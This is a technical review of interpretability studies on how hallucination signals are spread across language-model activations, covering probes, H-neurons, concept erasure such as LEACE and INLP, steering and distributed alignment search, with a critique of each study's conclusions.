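| 50 selected | 0.896 | 57% |
| 100 random | 0.840 | 36% |

A probe fitted to 100 random coordinates, a fortieth of the units, did about as well as the mean difference, which uses every coordinate and scored 0.834. This illustrates how little the number of units has to do with the number of directions, since the mean difference is limited to one direction given in advance, while the probe can choose any direction within its 100 units.

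Selection clearly helped at 100 coordinates. Lee and colleagues don't give results for 200 or 500 random coordinates, so we can't tell where the curves for selected and random coordinates would meet. In the medical study, they met at about 300 neurons.

Only four coordinates ranked in the top 20 in all five cross-validation folds, although any two training sets shared three quarters of their examples. This shows that most of the top 20 are replaceable. A few still seem to be consistently useful, because chance would almost never put even one coordinate in all five lists. Lee and colleagues go further and take the result as confirmation that no fixed set of neurons carries the signal.

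### H-neurons

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known claim that hallucination is localised. It reports that fewer than 0.1% of a model's feed-forward neurons can predict whether the model will hallucinate.

They sampled ten answers to each of many TriviaQA questions and kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without refusing to answer. GPT-4o marked the words that stated the answer. For every neuron in every layer, they averaged CETT over those words and, separately, over the rest of the response. They then trained an L1-penalised regression to distinguish the answer words of hallucinated responses from everything else, and called the neurons with positive weights "H-neurons".

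In six models, H-neurons made up between 0.001% and 0.035% of all neurons. There were roughly nine in Llama-3.1-8B and 160 in Mistral-7B. On balanced sets of new TriviaQA answers, classifiers using H-neurons were right 70% to 84% of the time, while classifiers using the same number of random neurons were right 56% to 68% of the time. The H-neuron classifiers also did better than the random-neuron ones on biomedical questions, and on questions about invented things in every model except Llama-3.1-8B.

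These results are compatible with a widely spread signal. A few dozen well-chosen neurons should beat a few dozen random ones even if thousands carry the signal, as happened in the medical study. Gao and colleagues don't compare the H-neurons with a probe on all neurons or with larger random sets, so their results don't show how much information the other 99.9% contain. The number of H-neurons is also small partly because a strong enough L1 penalty keeps few neurons. The same kind of penalty kept thousands of neurons from a single layer in the medical study.

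When several neurons carry nearly the same information, an L1 penalty tends to keep one and discard the others, and which one it keeps can depend on chance variation in the data. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) tested for this in Gemma 3 4B. Their L1 probes selected between four and ten of the model's 348,160 neurons per dataset. Of the 22 neurons selected across three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. When the researchers refitted the probe on resampled data, the Jaccard overlap between the selected sets (neurons in both sets divided by neurons in either) averaged 0.45 to 0.69. At most a quarter of the selected neurons also ranked among the top neurons under an L2 penalty.

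Even so, nine neurons gave an AUROC of 0.811 on TriviaQA, and eight gave 0.974 on BioASQ, a biomedical dataset. Gao and colleagues had excluded refusals, but Cavus and colleagues counted them as incorrect, so some of the "hallucinations" may be refusals that are easy to detect.

Their transfer tests use the labels, so they are better evidence than CKA that different neurons can carry a common signal. No neuron was selected on both NQ-Open, a set of web questions, and BioASQ, yet the NQ-Open probe scored 0.809 on BioASQ. But the common signal has limits. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tried six much more varied tasks, including legal questions, financial sentiment and code vulnerabilities. Its L1 probes averaged 0.783 on the task they were trained on and 0.563 on the others.

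### A small causal core?

Lee and colleagues argue that their result doesn't conflict with Gao and colleagues'. They suggest that a small core of neurons may cause hallucination while many later neurons merely reflect the state of that core, which is possible in principle. A probe could then use hundreds of units that have no effect on the output.

Gao and colleagues selected their neurons with a sparse probe, as Lee and colleagues did, and intervened afterwards, so the argument is wrong to assume that they chose the neurons for their causal effects. Interventions affected the selection only through the strength of the penalty, which Gao and colleagues chose partly to preserve the model's performance on TriviaQA when they suppressed the neurons.

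Their interventions also measured what they call over-compliance rather than factual error. They multiplied the H-neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 and recorded how often the models accepted false premises, followed misleading context, abandoned correct answers when challenged or obeyed harmful requests. These behaviours became more common as the factor rose, with some exceptions. They report no comparison with random neurons, so some of the change could come from disturbing the model in general.

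Two later experiments measured factual errors and did include random neurons:

- Vaddi and Vaddi set the H-neurons to zero in three models, using 200 held-out questions per task. The hallucination rate rose by 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Tripling the activations had a similarly negligible effect, as did changing random neurons.
- Cavus and colleagues found that suppressing the H-neurons lowered Gemma 3 4B's accuracy on TriviaQA from 0.496 to 0.472, compared with 0.482 for random neurons from the same layers. Doubling the activations also lowered accuracy slightly, to 0.490.

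Cavus and colleagues interpret the statistically significant drop from 0.496 as confirmation that the neurons have a causal role. But if the neurons caused hallucination, suppressing them should have made the model more accurate. A small loss of accuracy in both directions looks more like minor damage. Their significance test also compared suppressing these neurons with no intervention, rather than with suppressing random neurons, which produced a drop more than half as large.

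There is some evidence that H-neurons influence compliance, but very little that they cause wrong answers to ordinary questions. The difference between nine neurons and several hundred doesn't have to reflect a difference in what the neurons cause. Different penalties, numbers of labels and sets of candidate units could produce it even if both groups were sampling the same signal, spread over many units.

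### Neighbouring layers

The signal is also present in many layers. In Lee and colleagues' data, the best layer was between 12 and 18, depending on the model and dataset, and nearby layers did nearly as well. For Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, each layer from 17 to 21 scored above 0.93. Over all nine combinations of model and dataset, the middle layer averaged 0.941 and the last layer averaged 0.918.

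Lee and colleagues' LayerMix method scores every layer by cross-validation within the training data, trains a separate probe on each of the five best layers and averages the five predicted probabilities. LayerMix averaged 0.954, against 0.952 for the best single layer, and the improvement was statistically significant in six of the nine combinations. Averaging three or ten layers gave 0.952, and averaging all layers gave 0.944. The main practical benefit is not having to know the best layer in advance.

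Lee and colleagues interpret the gain from combining five layers as a sign that the layers complement each other. If the layers held five independent signals, each as strong as the best layer's, combining them would give an AUROC above 0.999. The actual gain corresponds to about 2% more squared separation. Neighbouring layers hold much of the same vector, so their probes probably make mostly the same mistakes. The small improvement may come only from averaging out errors in the five sets of fitted weights.

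## What happens when a direction is removed

If linear probes depend on a single direction, deleting it from the activations should stop them from working. In the usual test, called erasure, researchers choose a unit vector *u*, replace every activation *h* with

h′ = h − (u · h)u

and train a new probe on what remains. Lee and colleagues removed the mean difference this way in all nine of their combinations of model and dataset. The average AUROC of unpenalised logistic regression fell from 0.928 to 0.499, and every combination ended between 0.490 and 0.506.

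Cho and colleagues got the same collapse with RLACE (linear adversarial concept erasure), which learns the direction to remove. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes RLACE as a game between a linear predictor trained to recover the label and a projection of limited rank trained to prevent it. Cho and colleagues also tried iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a probe, removes its weight vector from the activations, and repeats the process on the remainder.

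| Model | Before | After RLACE | After 32 rounds of INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 0.766 | 0.482 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.792 | 0.505 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.941 | 0.479 | 0.73 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.918 | 0.498 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.908 | 0.505 | 0.75 |

Neither RLACE nor INLP counts the dimensions of the signal. If they did, the last two columns would contradict each other, because RLACE would give one dimension and INLP more than 32.

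### Why one removal is always enough

Give each example a label *y*, which is 1 for a hallucinated answer and 0 for a correct one, and let *p* be the probability that the probe assigns to hallucination. For logistic regression, the gradient of the average loss with respect to the weights is

gradient = average of (p − y)h

Now set all the weights to zero. Every example gets the same probability, and the best constant to choose is π, the share of hallucinated examples. The average of p·h is then π times the overall average activation, πμ₁ + (1 − π)μ₀, and the average of y·h is πμ₁. Subtracting the second from the first gives

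gradient at zero weights = −π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₀) = −π(1 − π)δ

If the two class averages coincide, δ is zero and so is the gradient. The logistic loss is convex, so a point with zero gradient is a global minimum, and no linear probe can fit these data better than a constant prediction. An L2 penalty doesn't change this, because it is also smallest at zero weights.

Removing the mean difference makes the class averages coincide, so the new probe has nothing to learn and its AUROC falls to 0.5. This happens whether the old probe relied on one direction or a thousand.

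Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove more generally that if the class averages are equal, no linear predictor can beat the best constant one under any loss that is convex in the prediction. By Jensen's inequality, replacing every activation with its class average never raises a linear predictor's expected loss. If the averages are equal, the predictor then makes the same prediction for every input. Conversely, if no linear predictor beats a constant under the ordinary cross-entropy loss, the class averages must be equal. If a linear probe falls to chance after erasure, we can therefore conclude only that the averages are now equal.

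Removing one direction is enough in these results because the labels have only two classes. The averages of two classes differ along a single line, however many dimensions the activations have, so removing that one direction makes them equal. With three classes, such as correct, wrong and refused, the differences between the averages would span at most two dimensions, so removing two directions would always be enough.

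Removing one direction can lower a linear probe's training AUROC from 1 to 0.5 even when the labels are random and there is no signal to remove. With as few examples as Lee and colleagues had for TruthfulQA, a probe can generally separate two randomly labeled groups perfectly on the training data. Removing the difference between the groups' means makes those means equal. No linear probe could then separate the groups, because a boundary that separated them would leave their means on opposite sides.

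### Held-out data and the choice of eraser

Lee and colleagues estimated the mean difference within each training fold, which they say prevents artefacts. This keeps information about the test answers out of the estimate, but it also guarantees an AUROC of about 0.5. Removing the direction equalises the two classes' averages on the training examples, and the new probe trains on those same examples, so its best weights are zero. It then gives every answer the same score, which produces an AUROC of 0.5 on any data, including the test fold. The small departures from 0.5 probably come from numerical error. A solver that stops slightly short of zero leaves tiny weights, and these can shift the AUROC because it depends only on how the scores rank the answers.

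Sampling error matters if researchers fit the eraser and the probe on different examples, because averages that match in one sample differ slightly in another. Sampling error can also push scores below 0.5. If researchers fit an eraser on a whole dataset and then split the data into folds, any difference left in the training folds must point the opposite way in the test fold. This might explain the scores of 0.479 and 0.482 in the table, though chance variation could too.

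RLACE's result also adds little to that of Lee and colleagues. Removing a single direction *u* with the formula above leaves a difference of δ − (u · δ)u between the class averages, which is zero only if *u* is parallel to δ. If RLACE removes one direction by this kind of projection and reduces linear probes to chance accuracy, the direction it has learned must be close to the mean difference. The two studies therefore performed much the same operation, although they found the direction in different ways.

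Any other linear map that sends δ to zero also works. Belrose and colleagues derive the one that changes the activations least on average, which they call LEACE. It measures how far each activation lies along the Fisher direction and moves the activation along the mean difference to cancel that amount. In the two-dimensional toy example, subtracting the mean difference replaces the first coordinate with a constant, while LEACE replaces it with its best linear prediction from the second coordinate. The average squared change is 1.56 for subtraction and 0.92 for LEACE. Linear probes score 0.50 after either method.

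### Why a second probe can still work

Several researchers have removed a probe's direction and found that another probe still worked. Li and colleagues, for example, trained a second probe orthogonal to the first.

A replication of contrast-consistent search found a more extreme case. This method finds a truth probe without labels by looking for a direction that gives consistent answers to a question and its negation. In UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, twenty successive probes, each at right angles to all the earlier ones, were almost equally accurate. Removing the first direction lowered accuracy only from 92% to 91%, but removing the mean difference lowered the accuracy of both these probes and supervised ones to about 50%.

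These results are consistent with the theorem, because removing a probe's weight vector usually leaves the class means different. In the two-dimensional example, the difference between the class means is (1, 0), while the best probe uses the Fisher direction, (0.78, −0.62).

| Direction removed | Direction left | AUROC afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | (0, 1) | 0.50 |
| Fisher direction | (0.62, 0.78) | 0.69 |

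The Fisher direction classifies better than the difference between the two class averages, but removing it harms linear probes less, because part of that difference is orthogonal to the Fisher direction and remains.

The surviving direction adds no new information about the label. Within each class, its score has a correlation of 0.28 with the Fisher score, which separates the classes by 2.5 standard deviations. A score with that correlation and no additional information about the label would separate them by 0.28 × 2.5 = 0.70 standard deviations, as the surviving direction's score does. Combining the two scores gives an AUROC of 0.96, the same as the Fisher score alone.

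### What the number of INLP rounds measures

The same effect can continue for many rounds. Suppose five uncorrelated coordinates each average 0.9 higher for hallucinated answers. In the first version of this example, their within-class variances are 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25. In the second, all five are 1. The table gives the AUROC of the best linear probe after each round of INLP, assuming the averages and variances are known exactly.

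| Weight vectors removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal variances | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Equal variances | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both versions have five informative coordinates and one mean difference, but INLP needs five rounds for the first and one for the second. When coordinates are uncorrelated, the number of rounds equals the number of different noise variances among the coordinates where the averages differ, rather than the number of those coordinates. If all the variances are equal, the best weight vector is the mean difference itself, so INLP finishes after removing it.

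Estimation error slows the decline further. A probe with thousands of weights and about a thousand examples partly fits noise, so its weight vector can be far from both the Fisher direction and the mean difference. If the cosine similarity between the weight vector and the mean difference is 0.3, removing the weight vector's direction leaves 95% of the gap between the averages. In GPT-2, the first INLP round caused the largest drop, but it only lowered the AUROC on training data from 1.00 to 0.94. A stronger L2 penalty would turn the weight vector towards the mean difference and probably reduce the number of rounds, even though the model would be the same.

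Cho and colleagues interpret the gradual decline under INLP in two ways. In an appendix, they say it fits their finding that most of the signal lies in a few directions. In the main text, they say it is equally consistent with a one-dimensional mechanism. The second reading is better, though the decline is also consistent with a high-dimensional mechanism. If INLP really removed signals one at a time, 32 removals should have exhausted a subspace of at most eight dimensions, yet the score was still 0.75.

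If a second, orthogonal probe beats chance, the first probe's weight vector wasn't parallel to the mean difference, so deleting a trained probe's direction isn't enough to erase a concept. But the second probe's accuracy is weak evidence for a second signal, particularly when it is only slightly better than guessing. In the replication of contrast-consistent search, even random, untrained probes averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets, once the experimenter had chosen which end of each direction to call "true".

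### In what sense the direction is "necessary"

Cho and colleagues point out that removing one direction is always enough to erase the linear information about a two-class label, so erasure can't distinguish a one-dimensional mechanism from an eight-dimensional one. They still conclude that the subspace they found is necessary for detection and "not a redundant correlate". Similarly, Lee and colleagues call the mean difference necessary.

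A linear probe trained in the ordinary way can't detect anything without a difference in averages, so the direction is necessary in that narrow sense. But the test can't rule out redundancy. Suppose a model stored the same signal in two coordinates with independent noise. A probe could still work after either coordinate was deleted, so neither would be necessary. But removing the mean difference, which runs through both, would reduce the AUROC to 0.5. RLACE also doesn't test the subspace of two to eight PLS components that Cho and colleagues describe, because it learns its own direction.

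The collapse to chance is not evidence that the mean difference reflects hallucination rather than some superficial feature of the answers, though Lee and colleagues list it among five reasons for thinking so. If their probes had detected writing style, removing the mean difference between the two styles would have produced the same collapse. Their check on length is much better evidence. They removed the part of the data that answer length could predict, and the AUROC changed by at most 0.003.

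The collapse also doesn't show that the removed direction held all the useful information. A linear probe gets nothing from the other dimensions alone, but they raise its AUROC when it also has the mean difference, as the suppressor does in the toy example.

A linear score can also have a high AUROC without reducing the training loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a score can have the same average in both classes and still rank them well. Suppose every correct answer scores 0, while hallucinated answers score 1 nine times in ten and −9 once in ten. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression would give this score no weight, but its AUROC is 0.90. Real activations are unlikely to be this skewed. Still, an AUROC of 0.5 after erasure applies only to the probe that researchers trained, and a method that optimised the ranking directly might score higher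 on the same activations.

### Tests that could give a different answer

A test is more informative if the theorem doesn't determine its result. The simplest such test is to measure whether the two probes' scores together do better on held-out data than the first score alone. In the toy example they wouldn't, because the second score is a noisy copy of the first. An improvement would suggest that the first probe had missed something, although the cause might be that the first probe was poorly estimated.

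The scores after erasure in both hallucination studies are for linear probes. A neural network may still recover the label because, as He and colleagues note, equal averages don't make the activations independent of it. If both classes were Gaussian with the same covariance, removing the mean difference would make their distributions identical, and every classifier would fall to 0.5. A neural network that still beat chance would show that the distributions differ in shape as well as position. Lee and colleagues found that a network did no better than a linear probe before erasure, but a network could still do better afterward if differences in shape duplicate information in the averages.

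Researchers can also train probes within subgroups, which can reveal a second dimension that a pooled test misses. In the truth model of Bürger and colleagues, for example, the pooled mean difference is 2t_G when there are equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, because the polarity-sensitive direction t_P cancels out. Removing t_G therefore reduces a probe trained on the pooled statements to chance. But true and false affirmative statements remain separated along t_P, as do negated ones in the opposite order, so a probe trained on either kind alone would still work.

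He and colleagues observed this kind of leftover signal in image models. They applied LEACE to embeddings from four general-purpose models, using 85 pairs of facial attributes, and tried to detect one attribute among images that had the same value of the other. Some signal remained in all four models. In chest X-rays of patients with the same diagnosis, they could still detect whether a patient had a chest tube. Their modified method equalises the averages within each group, which can require removing more than one direction. If it were applied to topics or kinds of error in text, the number of directions needed would measure how many distinct mean differences the groups have, up to the number of groups.

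Fitting the erasure on one dataset and testing it on another would be informative for the same reason. A researcher could remove the mean difference between correct and wrong answers to trivia questions, then train a new probe to detect unfaithful replies in dialogue. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this probe will fail, so a large drop in its accuracy would be good evidence that the two datasets share a direction. If the probe still worked, the result would be harder to interpret. Even if the two mean differences had a cosine similarity of 0.9, removing one would leave 44% of the other's length, and a probe could use that remainder if the noise along it was small. Reporting the size of the drop would therefore be more useful than reporting only whether the probe still beats chance.

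All of these tests measure what a classifier can read from stored activations. To study whether a language model itself relies on a concept, Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer in sequence and observed how the model's behaviour changed. They did this for parts of speech. A drop in performance reflects both the model's use of that information and any damage from the edit.

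## Interventions: how many directions change what the model says

A probe can detect hallucinations from a signal that the model doesn't use. For example, two coordinates of an activation could both record that a claim is false, while later layers use only one of them to choose the next word. A probe could work equally well on either coordinate, but only changing the one that later layers use would alter the answer.

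To find out which signals matter, researchers most often use steering, which adds a multiple α of a unit vector *v* to the activation while the model runs. If the change is small, its effect on an output, such as the log-odds of "Yes" against "No", is roughly

change in output = α (g · v)

Here *g* is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation, which is the direction that raises the output fastest. Probe training uses only activations and labels, so it doesn't optimise the weight vector to align with *g*. If the output in the two-dimensional toy example depended only on the first coordinate, steering along the Fisher direction, (0.78, −0.62), would have 78% of the effect of steering along the mean difference, even though the Fisher direction is the better detector. With thousands of coordinates, the reduction could be much larger.

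The same formula makes it hard to count directions by steering. Every vector that has a positive dot product with *g* raises the output, so steering can work along many directions even if the output depends on only one.

### Accurate probes with no effect on the output

The weight formula from Emneby and colleagues implies that a probe trained without a penalty is especially likely to point the wrong way, because chance covariance can give low-variance directions large weights. They also estimate how large. If the target has standard deviation 1 and activations have standard deviation σ along a direction unrelated to it, the typical weight with *n* examples is about

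1 / (σ√n)

With 8,000 examples, an unrelated direction with σ = 1 typically gets a weight of 0.01, while one with σ = 0.01 gets 1.1. A penalty of λ = 10,000 cuts the first weight to about 0.005 and the second to less than 0.0001. Without the penalty, low-variance directions can dominate the weight vector even if the model doesn't use them.

They tested this on two tasks, neither of which involves hallucination. The first used their birth-year probes for Llama-2-7B, with prompts such as "[name] was born in 19". They replaced the component of one person's activation along the probe's direction with another person's, then checked whether the predicted decade moved to that of the other person. The second task used a small transformer trained on sequences from a random process with three hidden states. An ideal predictor tracks the probability of each state, so they could edit those probabilities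 and compare the network's output with the exact correct answer.

The probes were compared with a direction (or, for the small transformer, a plane) found by distributed alignment search, which directly optimises the effect of the swap. All figures are squared errors, so lower is better.

| | Birth year: prediction | Birth year: intervention | Hidden states: prediction | Hidden states: intervention |
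|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised probe | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.0001 | 0.214 |
| Probe with best penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The unpenalised probe predicted best on both tasks, at least on the data used to fit it. But swapping along its direction for birth year did no better than leaving the model alone. The direction with the largest effect on the model's answer predicted birth year poorly, with an error of 0.69, compared with 1 for guessing the average.

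Chance covariance can't explain the result for the small transformer, because the researchers used every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. The low-variance directions did covary with the target, so a held-out test set would not have revealed that the output barely depended on them.

These swaps use differences that occur naturally between examples, so a swap along a low-variance direction hardly changes the activation. Steering studies usually add a vector of fixed length instead. That can push an activation far outside its normal range along a low-variance direction and might produce effects that never occur in ordinary use.

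"Best penalty" in the table means the one with the lowest intervention error. A stronger penalty made the interventions worse, and the mean difference corresponds to an unlimited penalty, so these results don't imply that the mean difference is always best for steering. They could plausibly explain why Marks and Tegmark's logistic regression direction had a weak effect in the 13B model.

### Steering on TruthfulQA

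Lee and colleagues found a similar contrast in a pilot experiment with hallucination labels. They steered layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B and measured the model's MC1 score on TruthfulQA, the share of questions where it gives the correct option a higher probability than any incorrect option. Steering along the mean difference moved the score by 0.058 from one end of the range of α to the other. Steering along ten random directions produced no trend, with scores between 0.321 and 0.342.

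Steering along the weight vector of a full logistic regression probe had no more effect on the model's choices than steering along a random direction. It gave scores between 0.325 and 0.330, within the range for random directions, even though full probes were much better detectors than the mean difference in the rest of the study.

The pilot covers one model and one dataset, and the paper describes it inconsistently. Lee and colleagues define the mean difference as the hallucinated average minus the factual one, so adding a positive multiple of it should move an activation towards hallucination. But they say it moves the activation away from hallucination, and report that it made the model more truthful. This is probably a sign error; otherwise, the direction had the opposite effect to the one they claim.

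Random vectors are also an easy control to beat. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given direction, including *g*. Beating random vectors suggests that the output depends on the mean difference, but possibly for reasons that have little to do with truth. A harder control would be a direction along which activations vary as much as they do along the mean difference, such as a leading principal component or the difference between two topics.

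Cho and colleagues ran a larger test, in which the models wrote their own answers. They learned a direction from 200 TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the other 617. They added it at every token position in the layer where detection worked best. They used the probe's weight vector for Qwen2-7B and a PLS direction for the other five models. At the strongest settings, the added vector was a quarter as long as an average activation.

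In Qwen2-7B, the error rate was 56% without steering. It rose to 61% at one end of the steering range and fell to 52% at the other, a difference of 9.1 percentage points. The table gives this difference for all six models. A positive number means the error rate was lower at the end that should favour correct answers.

| Model | Learned direction | Random direction | Perpendicular direction |
|---|---|---|---|
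| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

According to the abstract, steering shifted hallucination rates by 9.1 points on six models, but only the two Qwen models shifted by that amount, and the average was 6.8. The twelve control effects are typically about 2 points, a rough estimate of the noise. Three of the steering effects are far larger than this, but Gemma's is not. Cho and colleagues subtract the perpendicular control's effect from the learned direction's and report a "specificity" of 7.3 points for Gemma. Most of that comes from the control, which changed the error rate more than the learned direction did.

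The way Cho and colleagues scored the answers is a bigger weakness. They counted an answer as correct if it shared more words with the benchmark's correct answers than with its incorrect ones, so steering could change the score by changing the model's wording. In a separate test on 300 answers from Qwen2-7B, these scores often differed from the judgments of a language model. Cho and colleagues therefore did not report detection scores for generated answers, and the same doubt applies to their steering results.

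These results are reasonable evidence that a learned direction can affect answers to TruthfulQA, at least in some models. The practical gain is small. Half of the 9.1-point range comes from making Qwen2-7B worse, and even at the best setting the model got most questions wrong. Li and colleagues achieved a much larger improvement by steering a few dozen attention heads at once, each along its own direction. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025), which uses a probe on a separate observer model, reports that steering along one direction changed hallucination rates.

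Neither result shows how many directions the model uses. As Cho and colleagues point out, a steering effect shows that one direction matters, whether the mechanism has one dimension or many.

### Detection without correction

Steering had no reliable benefit in the medical study, and the result was even starker in a later experiment on trivia questions. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) asked seven models 500 questions from TriviaQA and counted an answer as a hallucination if it didn't match the reference answer. They trained probes on activations from the end of the prompt and the first few tokens of the answer.

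To steer the model, they took the mean difference within the probe's principal components, converted it back to the original coordinates and added it at the last position before the answer, in one layer. They tried six strengths, three adding the vector and three subtracting it, and counted how many wrong answers became correct.

| Model | Correct without steering | Probe AUROC | AUROC of output confidence | Wrong answers corrected |
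|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117M) | 13% | 0.677 | 0.645 | 0% |
| Pythia-160M | 10% | 0.583 | 0.575 | 0% |
| Pythia-410M | 21% | 0.668 | 0.711 | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 33% | 0.726 | 0.749 | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 29% | 0.705 | 0.730 | 0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 44% | 0.660 | 0.761 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64% | 0.671 | 0.752 | 0% |

Output confidence is the probability the model gave to its own answer, adjusted for length. It detected errors better than the probe in the five largest models. (The text puts the largest gap at 0.157, but the table's figures give 0.101.)

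Roy and colleagues offer two explanations. The direction may only correlate with hallucination, or the intervention may have been too narrow, since they changed one layer at one position. Cho and colleagues, by contrast, steered at every position.

Correcting wrong answers is also a demanding test of steering. On TruthfulQA, a model may have learned both the misconception and the truth, and steering might change which one it gives. A model that gets a trivia question wrong may not have learned the answer, and steering towards "truthful" can't supply it. If the direction tracks uncertainty, as the strong results for output confidence suggest it might, steering along it could make the model hedge or refuse, and the study wouldn't have counted either as a correction.

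The uniform 0% correction rates are a reason for caution, though Roy and colleagues treat them as a sign of robustness. The seven models gave about 2,400 wrong answers in total, so testing six steering strengths made more than 14,000 attempts. If steering had changed many of those answers, a few should have become correct by luck. The correction rate also stayed at 0% when the models sampled their words at random instead of always choosing the most likely one, although resampling would normally correct some answers even without steering. An intervention that had no effect on the output would produce this pattern, and Roy and colleagues don't report how often steering changed an answer.

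The study is therefore only weak evidence that hallucination directions have no causal role. It does show that being able to detect hallucinations doesn't guarantee being able to correct them.

### Distributed alignment search

Steering tests one direction at a time. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the smallest set of directions that controls an outcome. It learns *k* perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of a matrix R, and uses them to swap part of one activation for part of another. Given the activation h₁ of a correct answer and h₂ of an incorrect one, the swap produces

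h₁′ = h₁ + RRᵀ(h₂ − h₁)

This activation matches the incorrect answer in the *k* chosen dimensions and the correct answer in all the others. Training adjusts R so that the swap flips the prediction as often as possible. Researchers repeat the process for different values of *k* to see how many dimensions they need to swap.

Cho and colleagues ran DAS on five models and concluded that at most five dimensions carry the effect. They describe DAS as their only method that puts a limit on the number of causal dimensions. The table gives AUROCs on TruthfulQA, with the highest in each row in bold.

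| Model | k=1 | k=2 | k=3 | k=5 | k=8 | k=16 | k=32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 0.751 | 0.742 | 0.741 | **0.762** | 0.748 | 0.750 | 0.735 |
| GPT-2-Large | **0.784** | 0.783 | 0.763 | 0.779 | 0.739 | 0.754 | 0.750 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.943 | **0.944** | **0.944** | 0.941 | 0.938 | 0.943 | 0.935 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.924 | 0.925 | **0.927** | 0.919 | 0.914 | 0.917 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.909 | 0.905 | **0.916** | 0.915 | 0.912 | 0.903 | 0.894 |

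The curves are almost flat. With a single dimension, the score is within 0.011 of the peak in every model and within 0.003 in three of them. GPT-2's score falls from one dimension to three, rises at five and falls again, so differences of about 0.01 are probably noise. The peak positions therefore give little reason to prefer three or five dimensions over one.

Even if the curve were steeper, a peak at three dimensions would show at most that three are enough, and the model could still use many more. Swapping every dimension replaces the correct answer's activation with the incorrect one's, which is certain to transfer its prediction too. With perfect fitting, adding dimensions could therefore never make the best swap less effective. The decline at 32 dimensions must come from the difficulty of fitting R, which for Mistral-7B has about 131,000 entries to learn from only around a thousand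 examples.

The experiment also didn't test what the models write. Cho and colleagues applied DAS to stored activations and checked whether the swap flipped a classifier's prediction, without running the rest of the language model. If that classifier is linear, one dimension is always enough. Let R be the single unit vector along the classifier's weights *w*. After the swap, the score is

w · h₁ + w · (h₂ − h₁) = w · h₂

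Leaving out the constant, the correct answer now has the same score as the incorrect answer. This holds however many directions the language model uses, because every linear probe depends on one direction. It may also be why the curves are so flat.

Emneby and colleagues used DAS to test the model itself, by putting the swapped activation back into Llama-2-7B and measuring the decade it predicted. Swapping one direction cut the error from 13.7 to 6.4. The remaining error could mean that the model also uses other directions for birth year, or that it never learned some of the dates. Running the same test with hallucination labels, and increasing *k* until the effect on the output levelled off, would count causal dimensions much better than any experiment on stored activations.

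### Several perpendicular directions that flip "Yes" and "No"

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, searched for directions by their effect on a running model. They gave five instruction-tuned models simple statements about cities, chemical elements and animals, and allowed them to answer only "Yes" or "No". Each label records whether a statement is true, and the models almost always judged the statements correctly before any intervention.

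The search used gradient descent to find vectors that met three conditions. Adding the vector had to turn "No" into "Yes" on false statements, removing it had to turn "Yes" into "No" on true ones, and the model's responses to unrelated instructions had to stay nearly the same. For each model, the search covered sets of up to five perpendicular vectors. All combinations of these vectors with non-negative weights form a set called a concept cone. Each cone was tested by drawing 64 random directions from it and measuring how often removing each one turned a truthful answer into an untruthful one.

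| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6% | 45.1% | 67.2% | 78.9% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 43.1% | 27.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% |

In the three larger models, directions from a five-dimensional cone flipped nearly every answer. Yu and colleagues conclude that at least five dimensions mediate truth in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and that the mean difference captures only part of this structure. The declines in the smaller models are harder to interpret because Qwen2.5-3B did better with four dimensions than with two, which suggests that the search sometimes failed to find the best vectors.

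A five-dimensional cone could still work even if the answer depended on the activation only through its projection onto one direction, *g*. Five perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine similarity of about 0.45 with *g*, because the squares of five such cosines add up to 1. Adding any of these vectors raises the projection, and so does adding any non-negative combination of them, since its cosine similarity with *g* is at least as high. Removing a vector could have the same effect if activations for true statements had a large component along it.

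Researchers could check for this by subtracting the part of each cone vector that lies along *g* and testing whether the remainder still flips answers. They would have to compute *g* separately for each prompt, because real models aren't linear and *g* therefore varies. If the remainders still flipped answers, the case for several causal directions would be much stronger.

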